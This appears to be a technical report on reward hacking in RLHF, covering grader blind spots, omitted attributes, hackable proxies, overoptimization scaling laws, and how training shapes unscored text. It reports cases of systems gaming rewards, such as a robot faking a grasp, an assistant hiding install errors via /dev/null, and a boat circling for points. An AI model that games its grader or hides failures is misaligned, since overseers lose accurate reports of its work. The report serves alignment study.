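# Reward hacking through what the reward cannot see in RLHF

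## How RLHF scores a response, and what the grader sees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare pairs of outputs, a neural network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Early experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, and the method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one part of post-training, the series of steps that turns a program that only continues text into a usable assistant.

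In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. Human evaluators watched pairs of video clips and picked the better one. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators did as asked and preferred the clips that looked like a grasp, but a flat picture from one angle did not contain the information they needed to tell a real grasp from a false one. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post on the case, reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

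In RLHF, a person or a program scores what the language model writes, often based on only part of it.

### From comparisons to a score

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The response ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence (EOS) token or reaches the length limit, so a model has to learn to stop. In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution π over whole responses y to a prompt x. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

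Training a policy requires a grader, meaning whatever produces the reward: a person, a network, an AI judge or a hand-written check. People are too slow to grade everything directly, since reinforcement learning on an Atari game can take thousands of hours of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked contractors to compare clips of one to two seconds and trained a network to predict their answers. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and about 700 were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robotics tasks. They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people gave more consistent answers that way. The contractors were told to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", so their judgements could not account for anything the clip didn't show.

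The network that learns from these comparisons is the reward model. For text it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, often computed from the model's internal state at the EOS token. Training minimises this loss over many pairs of responses to the same prompt:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, "chosen" is the response the person preferred, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. If the two scores are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the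 two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

The formula includes people's choices but not their reasons, so the reward model can lower its loss by using any feature of the text that helps predict those choices, even one people wouldn't name if asked. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This accounts for slips of attention, but not for an error that all raters make in the same direction, such as the one the robot hand produced.

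### Training against the score

With the reward model fixed, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, so a sampled response that is twice as likely as it was under π_ref contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and a higher β keeps the policy closer to π_ref and leaves it less room to raise the score. The penalty applies to every token the policy writes, including tokens that no grader reads.

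In policy-gradient training, the policy samples a response to a prompt, the grader scores it, and an update to the network's weights makes the response more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. The two best-known variants differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each token, and limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network and compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. Lambert gives GRPO's rule as the score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two get +1 and the others get −1. If all four score 1, none differs from the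 mean, so the reward does not change the policy.

A verifiable reward is an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches or a program passes its tests, and it typically gives a score of exactly 1 or 0. Much of the training on mathematics and code now uses verifiable rewards, and Lambert notes that many implementations turn off the KL penalty there. No human rates the responses in this setting, but the automatic grader still receives only part of the output and judges only part of what it receives.

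### What reaches the grader

Let y be everything the policy produces and v(y) the view of it that the grader gets. The reward is then r(v(y)), not r(y). (The reward also depends on the prompt, omitted here to keep the notation short.) For the robot, y is the movement of a hand in three dimensions and v(y) is a two-dimensional video. For a language model, v(y) might be the full response, its first thousand tokens, or just the final answer extracted by a script.

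Two outputs with the same v(y) get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere and however much the designers care about the difference. Even a perfect judge of v(y) would score them the same, so the reward model is not at fault.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a human judge who sees only part of what happened. The person infers what probably happened from what is visible, and prefers whichever output is better on average under that belief. The paper's example is an AI assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages to /dev/null, which discards whatever it receives on Unix systems. When the user sees no error, the assistant may have done nothing, or the installation may have failed and the error message been discarded. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them.

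Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the same events always produce the same view. When the person sees only part of what happens, RLHF selects policies for how good their behaviour looks to that person. If such a policy falls short of the best one, it inflates the person's estimate of its results, gives up some real performance to make a better impression, or does both. The paper describes an exception that it calls unrealistic, in which a person who knows precisely how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about its environment could give correct feedback without looking at anything. Real raters judge unfamiliar outputs from a policy that keeps changing, so they can guess wrongly about the hidden part in ways the policy can learn to use.

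### Three kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a property of the output that the designers care about and the reward does not track. It can come about in three ways, which r and v help to tell apart:

- The property is hidden from the grader: a good output and a bad one have the same v(y). The force in a robot's joints, for instance, does not show on video.
- The grader ignores it: the two views differ, but they get the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the case of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed grader scores alike.
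- The grader mistakes something else for it: the worse output gets the higher score. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that learned reward models correlate very strongly with length, so a padded answer can beat a better short one.

The difference affects which repair works. Adding white lines to the scene helped the robot hand's evaluators because the missing information was depth, and the lines restored it to v(y). Showing more of the text to a reward model that gives long answers higher scores would help little. A single case can also involve more than one kind. For example, the missing depth information let the evaluators mistake a robot hand in front of an object for a hand around it.

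Christiano and colleagues tested whether human comparisons of videos could replace a known reward in robotics tasks. The standard versions of these tasks subtract reward for large joint torques. Human raters cannot see torques, so the researchers removed that penalty from the reward. This was reasonable, because no comparison of videos could have recovered it. But they also used the reward without the penalty to measure their results, so a robot that strained its joints would not have scored lower.

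A reward model can have blind spots that its rater did not have. In one variant of the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training and did not update the reward model afterward. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The rater in these tests was a program that always preferred the clip that earned more reward in the game itself, so its comparisons contained no errors. But it had compared only clips from the start of training, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving comparisons as the policy changes.

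### The same problem without human raters

Hand-written rewards also have blind spots, so human perception and the networks that imitate it are not the only causes. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the points would reflect the aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

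The scoring rule counted targets exactly but gave no weight to finishing, so this is a case of an ignored property, unlike the case where depth was hidden from the evaluators. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding intermediate steps to make a goal easier to learn. These extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they meet a particular mathematical condition, and in this game going in circles came to score best.

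Reward hacking is the usual name for all of these cases, in which a system gains proxy reward, the reward actually optimised, in ways that do not serve the intended goal or that harm it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for cases in which optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also counts under-investment in qualities that nobody measures. This wider definition suits blind spots better, since many of them lead to neglect rather than a clever exploit. In language models, reward hacking can produce degenerate output, text of no use to a reader, such as endless repetition, filler, gibberish or an answer that never stops, which is similar to the Pong volleys.

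Under r(v(y)), two outputs that differ only in a hidden part get the same score, so it is not literally true that a reward function implicitly rewards what it cannot see, as these cases suggest. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom but not for the kitchen, the kitchen may stay dirty, but the proxy never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner strictly prefers. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two clean.

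The reward ignores the kitchen in both versions, but it makes the robot work against its owner in only one. So the slogan is true only if the neglected property is somehow linked to what is scored. The property might compete with something that scores, as the kitchen and bedroom do with the attic, or its absence might make a response look better, as with the error messages. Training might also change the unscored text as a side effect of rewarding the rest. Without some link like these, the reward leaves a behaviour uncorrected, which can be bad enough, but doesn't encourage it.

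## When an unmeasured quality is sacrificed

A reward can work against a quality it leaves out when that quality competes with the rewarded ones for a limited resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case with a model in which a designer cares about several things but rewards an AI system for only some of them.

### What happens to omitted attributes

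The model represents a state s of the world as L numerical attributes, and the designer's true utility U rises with each of them. The proxy reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those. Resources are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the rest. Each attribute has a lower bound. The AI system changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

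Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. If one were still above its bound, the system could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this freed to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would go up, so the process could not have settled. This argument does not depend on the method of optimisation or on how much the designer values the omitted attribute.

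Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose that every lower bound is 0, that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and that it raises the two scored attributes equally while staying at the limit:

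| State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small gain in a scored attribute reduces an unscored one by only a seventh as much, so optimizing the incomplete proxy raises true utility. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the loss is seven times the gain. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and subtracts 1.86 from true utility. Someone watching only the proxy would see it improve throughout.

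Driving an omitted attribute to its lower bound does not always reduce utility. A system that started at (0, 0, 10, 0), with a utility of 10, would end with a utility of 14.1. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 5, optimising the proxy would lead to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a stronger theorem, which gives conditions that guarantee a loss. First, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough lower bound. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually brings utility below u, however low u is. In the proof, compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy value among those with utility of at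 least u. From that state, the system can make the same exchange as before, trading a little of the omitted attribute for a scored one to raise the proxy further, so the proxy's maximum must lie where utility is below u.

The guarantee also requires the compactness condition. Diminishing returns and rising costs are typical reasons it holds, because they make trades that were worthwhile at first progressively worse. In the worked example, the lower bounds of 0 limit the damage, so utility stops falling at 14.1.

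### A response with a token budget

The same numbers can describe a language model's response. Suppose a response has at most 100 tokens, and each of four qualities grows as the square root of the tokens used for it. The squares of the qualities are then the token counts, which again add up to at most 100. Suppose also that the grader scores the explanation and the worked example, but not the checking of facts or the warnings about exceptions. A response with 1 token each for the explanation and example, and 49 each for the checks and warnings, has far too little explanation, so training on the proxy first improves it. The response is best with 25 tokens for each quality. Further training moves it towards 50 tokens of explanation, 50 of example, and no checks or warnings.

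A trained model need not go that far. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that behaviour reflects a mixture of the reward and the designer's own priorities. Their model adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. If the designer gives a quality weight w and the reward gives it weight r, its effective weight is

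- λr + (1 − λ)w if the grader evaluates it
- (1 − λ)w if the grader does not

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that a system with a limited budget gives an unevaluated quality no more than the designer would want, and generally less. In the 100-token example, if every w and r is 1 and λ is one half, the best split under the effective weights is 40, 40, 10 and 10 tokens, with a utility of about 19. The checks and warnings are shorter but still present, and utility is only about 1 below the maximum of 20. As λ approaches 1, utility falls towards 14.1, the value under the pure proxy.

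They also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate evaluation. Ten tools have 45 pairs, and twenty have 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows about as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities evaluated falls towards zero. This follows from their assumption that a fixed fraction of pairs each adds a separate quality, and they propose experiments to test it.

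They claim that a grader who reads everything and gives a single overall score still evaluates only one dimension, which seems too strong. In their own model, the designer's utility is a single number, and a reward equal to it would cause no distortion. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that a single score can perfectly represent the ordering a task needs. The distortion comes from omitting or misjudging a quality, and a grader can combine several qualities into one number without doing either.

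### Without a trade-off

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that a system optimising some variables will often set the others to extreme values. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that this is likely when the system pushes the optimised variables to unusual values, but less clear when those variables only need to reach ordinary ones.

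In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, there is pressure to lower an omitted attribute only if lowering it frees something that can raise a scored one. A true date in a response takes about as many tokens as a false one, so a token limit creates no pressure to replace one with the other. But finding the true date may take research, and then accuracy competes with the scored attributes for effort.

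Scored and unscored qualities sometimes improve together. Wang and Huang give the example of reasoning effort that makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. If the grader scores only accuracy, coherence can "free-ride" on that effort. In their model, this reduces the under-investment in unscored qualities but does not eliminate it as long as some unscored quality is imperfectly correlated with everything the grader scores.

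Another way to remove the trade-off is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system does this, and the proxy correctly values the other attributes, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. They also consider updating the proxy as the state changes. Holding the omitted attributes fixed can block improvements, though. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the two omitted attributes already use 98 of the 100 available, so the scored ones cannot improve. Utility stays at 16, which prevents the fall to 14.1 but also the rise to 20. Protecting a large set of attributes is also hard when nobody has listed them. The KL penalty in RLHF is a rough substitute, because it penalizes changes to the policy whether they improve a response or damage it.

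### Hackable rewards

A trade-off can exist without training ever finding it. Skalse and colleagues define a property of the rewards themselves, which does not depend on how training proceeds. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected values of the two rewards. If one is the proxy and the other the true reward, then some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

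Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are available. The cleaning robot whose reward leaves out only the kitchen has an unhackable proxy as long as it either always cleans a given room or never does. This changes if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is now hackable.

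Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. If the set of policies includes all those that give every action some probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. But for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, some unhackable proxies do not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The first result is more relevant to language models because they normally give every token some probability, although a real network cannot represent every possible policy.

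This standard is strict because one bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either of them. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### When looking good has a cost

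People who see only part of the work can create another kind of trade-off, between doing well and appearing to do well. Lang and colleagues compare the true value of a course of events, G, with the value that a person would expect after seeing only the visible part, G_obs. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). They define two failures by comparison with the best possible policy:

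- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy causes more overestimation on average and looks better to the person.
- *Overjustification*: the policy causes less underestimation on average but has a lower true value.

Suppose that skipping a software installation is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −4. A person who sees no message, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the assistant hid a failure rather than skipped the installation, rates the result at −1. A hidden failure therefore scores 3 points more than it is worth, and higher than a failure with a visible error message.

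Overjustification happens when the person is too suspicious. In another example from the paper, an assistant installs NumPy, a software library, and the normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A person who takes the empty log to mean that the assistant skipped the step will give a higher score to an assistant that prints a long log, even though they would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student with a weekly one-hour meeting. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, which makes the report more informative but the meeting less useful, because no time is left to discuss what to do next.

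Knowing what the person believes helps, but it isn't always enough. In four tests with a simulated person, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the person's partial view found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Even with this correction, some different outcomes produce the same log, so unlimited comparisons cannot establish their separate values. The analysis also assumes that people average the value of everything that might have happened, which real people don't do.

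### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a curve much like the one in the worked example. Human judgements of true quality would have been expensive, so they replaced the human with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

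They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With either method, the gold score rose at first and later fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. These formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

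The coefficients α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

More data and larger proxies improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. It did not improve the score at a given distance, though this result might depend on the training settings.

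Gao and colleagues considered whether random error in the proxy could explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores would raise the gold score by less than expected but would never lower it. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy. They instead attributed most of the fall to proxies failing on responses unlike their training data. They described this as a failure to depend on relevant features and compared it to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes.

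That is an interpretation, since they did not remove a particular feature and measure the effect. Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are fairly common, can also produce a fall. In the theory, as summarised by *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when the true goal has heavier tails than the error, but further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tails get heavier. Much of this work assumed that the goal and the error are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped that assumption and found that doing so makes no essential difference when both have light tails.

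The experiment also did not test what happens to text that the grader never receives, because the gold and proxy models scored the same responses. And because the gold model defined true quality, its mistakes could not appear in the results. Gao and colleagues cite the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object as an example of an error their design does not capture.

Later experiments had similar results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against AI judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict. The full training curves include early gains and late reversals that reporting only the best checkpoint would hide, although each curve comes from a single run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold reward grew roughly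 as √(log M), though a formula based on log M fitted almost as well. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only about 40%, so postponing the peak takes many more comparisons.

### Harmful and helpful errors

Some recent theory asks how complete a reward would have to be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study rewards that depend only on outcomes, and systems capable enough to find whatever policy scores best. They prove a lower bound on the information about the designer's preferences that such a reward must contain to keep the expected result above a safety threshold:

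information ≥ (1/p) · D

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the results of optimising an arbitrary reward fall further below the threshold. If p is one in a million and D is 2.3 bits, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitively large, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

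The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about another. People's preferences are much more regular than that, and reward models rely on this regularity to score responses outside their training data. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a version in which groups of outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement could stay just as large. But under mild conditions, a result they call Goldilocks' Law shows that even a reward with very little information can improve on an uninformed policy if a KL penalty restrains optimisation enough. The law proves that a suitable reward and level of restraint exist, but doesn't provide a way to find them.

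*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an inaccurate reward can sometimes train a policy faster than the true one. In its example, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, accurate rewards lead the policy to settle on it for a long time, because training reinforces a response in proportion to its current probability. Scoring the mediocre response at −1 avoids this delay. The time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at first. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

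Other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never gives. Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design a measure of reward model accuracy that leaves out errors likely to be harmless. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the resulting improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

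They also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only if the response followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. The all-or-nothing reward gives the same score for following one instruction as for following neither, which was an advantage here. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases with one much easier instruction where the half points taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

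## How training changes text that is never scored

Training changes even the text that never reaches the grader. How that text changes depends mainly on whether the model writes it before or after the scored text.

Let s be the scored text and u the unscored text, so the reward is r(s). A language model writes one token at a time, so unscored text can influence only the scored text that comes after it.

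OpenAI's 2019 code for RLHF on language models could leave the end of a response unscored. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains that in the stylistic tasks, the policy always generated 24 tokens, even if it produced an EOS token earlier. The code then cut the response at the first full stop from about token 16 onward, removing up to eight tokens, and the reward model scored only what remained.

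### Unscored text at the end

A policy-gradient update moves the network's weights in the direction

E[r(s) · ∇log π(s, u)]

where ∇log π(s, u) is the change of weights that makes this particular output more likely, and E is the average over outputs that the policy samples. The effect on u follows in four steps:

1. The policy writes s and then u, so π(s, u) = π(s) · π(u|s). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the update splits into a part for s and a part for u. The part for u is E[r(s) · ∇log π(u|s)].
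2. Hold s fixed and average over the possible endings. The score r(s) is the same for all of them, which leaves r(s) times the sum of π(u|s) · ∇log π(u|s) over every u.
3. Because ∇log π equals ∇π/π, each term in that sum is just ∇π(u|s). The sum is the gradient of the total probability of all endings. That total is always 1, so its gradient is 0.
4. This holds for every s, so E[r(s) · ∇log π(u|s)] = 0.

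Lambert uses the same identity to justify baselines. Subtracting a typical score from the reward makes training less noisy and leaves the expected update unchanged, as long as the subtracted number does not depend on the token being chosen. For u, the whole score meets this condition. The extension to unscored text and the worked examples below are original to this report.

Suppose that after a given s the policy stops cleanly 90% of the time and rambles 10%, and that training adjusts the log-odds of a clean stop. If s scores 1, a sampled clean stop raises the log-odds by 0.1 times the step size, and a sampled ramble lowers them by 0.9 times the step size. Rambling causes the larger change but is sampled less often, so the average change, in units of the step size, is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

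The reward does not implicitly favor gibberish in an unscored ending, because sensible endings to the same answer earn the same score. If a good answer happens to end in gibberish, that single update makes the gibberish more likely, but over many samples the effects of updates on different endings cancel out.

The cancellation requires an update whose size does not depend on u. GRPO breaks this condition when it divides by response length, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies as a source of length bias. GRPO and PPO also differ in how much noise they add. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, including those in u. PPO's reward-predicting network, if accurate, gives the tokens in u no credit or blame, even in a single sample, because nothing can change the score once s is complete.

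### Drift and side effects

Even when the expected push is zero, u drifts because training uses a finite number of samples. In the example, the individual pushes have a standard deviation of 0.3 step sizes. If they are independent and the probabilities stay near 90% and 10%, then 10,000 samples typically shift the log-odds by about 0.3 × √10,000 = 30 step sizes, in either direction. For comparison, a reward that gave 1 for a clean stop and 0 for rambling would push by an average of 0.09 step sizes per sample, or 900 in total. Random drift is much slower than learning from such a reward, but the original reward does not reverse it.

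An experiment with random rewards gives some idea of what drift can do. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, without a KL penalty, scoring each response 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible responses, still fell steadily with clipping, the limit that PPO puts on each update, and rose without it.

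The zero result covers only effects proportional to the step size. Chen and colleagues derive a smaller effect, proportional to the square of the step size, that does not cancel. For a choice between two options without clipping, entropy tends to fall if the more likely option's probability is below 0.824 and to rise if it is above. If this carries over to the example, a policy that stops cleanly 90% of the time would slowly come to do so less consistently.

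Clipping works in the other direction, because it restricts increases in probability more for rare tokens than for common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates this with the usual limit of 20%. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the limit, which is impossible, so its increases are never clipped.

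The effect on accuracy was mixed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on hard competition problems fluctuated with little improvement. R1-Distill-Llama-8B went from 65.6% to 76.6% on a standard mathematics test within 100 steps of unclipped training, then dropped sharply around step 150 when its gradients exploded. The comparison with u is loose because the coin flips applied to whole responses, whereas in ordinary training a real signal drives s, and u comes from the same network.

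That shared network is the other reason u can change. An update that improves s also moves weights that the model uses to write u. If g is the update direction for s and η the step size, log π(u|s) changes by approximately

η · g · ∇log π(u|s)

This effect is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular, and in general they have no reason to be. A model that learns a confident tone for its scored paragraphs will probably use it in the unscored ones too, which may be good or bad for the reader. Unlike random drift, the effect can keep pointing the same way. It then grows in proportion to the number of updates and could matter more in a long training run. Leaving u out of the update would remove the sampling noise but not this effect.

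### Unscored text at the start

If u comes first, π(u, s) = π(u) · π(s|u), and the part of the update that acts directly on u is E[r(s) · ∇log π(u)]. The score is no longer a constant for a given choice of u, because the choice affects which s follows. Let V(u) be the average score of the text that follows u, and V̄ the average of V(u) over all openings. The baseline identity allows V̄ to be subtracted, which gives

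E[(V(u) − V̄) · ∇log π(u)]

Training therefore makes an opening more likely if it leads to above-average scores and less likely if it leads to below-average ones. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes the same split in the usual setup for reasoning models, where the model outputs a reasoning trace and a final answer, and the verifier checks only the answer.

Suppose a policy uses two openings equally often. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The first opening leads to success 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.7, so the first opening gets an advantage of +0.2 and the second −0.2, although the grader reads neither. The advantage depends on how often an opening leads to success, so a false statement that helps the model reach the right answer gains as much as an equally helpful true one.

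It is fair to say here that training "implicitly rewards" an opening, but only for its influence on s. On average, training does not favor an opening without that influence over another that leads to the same scores, and the same is true of text at the end. This also applies to parts of an opening. When a response succeeds, the update reinforces every sentence in it, including a pointless remark next to a useful step. Over many samples, though, the remark becomes more likely only to the extent that it raises the chance of success itself. Text between two scored passages can become more likely through its influence on the later passage, but not the earlier one.

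*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can change unscored reasoning, both because the reasoning influences later tokens and because what the model learns about its output can generalise to its reasoning.

### The pull of the reference model

A KL penalty gives the policy a reason to care about text that the grader never reads. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generators, includes a short proof of where training ends up if it reaches the optimum. The proof works for any kind of output y. Define

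π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs. The RLHF objective then equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. It takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(r/β), and rescales them to add up to 1.

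For an unscored opening, adding up the probabilities of everything that could follow gives

π*(u) ∝ π_ref(u) · E[exp(r(s)/β) | u]

with the average taken over the reference model's continuations. At β = 1, success has a weight of about 2.72 and failure a weight of 1. The first opening in the example gets 0.9 × 2.72 + 0.1 = 2.55, and the second gets 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 = 1.86. The share of the first rises from 50% to 2.55/(2.55 + 1.86), or 58%. At β = 0.1, success has a weight of about 22,000, and the share is 64%.

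Making the penalty ten times weaker adds only six points to the share, which approaches 9/14, or about 64.3%, as β approaches zero. The increase is small because the best policy also improves what comes after the opening. At β = 1, success rises from 90% to 96% after the first opening and from 50% to 73% after the second. At β = 0.1, both succeed almost every time, so choosing one opening over the other gains little.

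If a model could not improve its success rate after either opening, it could score better only by changing how often it used each one. It would do best to use the first opening 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. So the reward puts the most pressure on unscored text when the model depends on that text to score well.

For an unscored ending, every possible u after a given s has the same factor exp(r(s)/β), which cancels:

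π*(u|s) = π_ref(u|s)

When the penalty covers u, the best ending is whatever the reference model would have written. This protects u from drift but also preserves the reference model's faults. If the reference model rambles after 10% of its answers, so does the best policy. If there is no penalty, or the software applies it only to the tokens in s, π(u|s) drops out of the objective and every ending is equally good.

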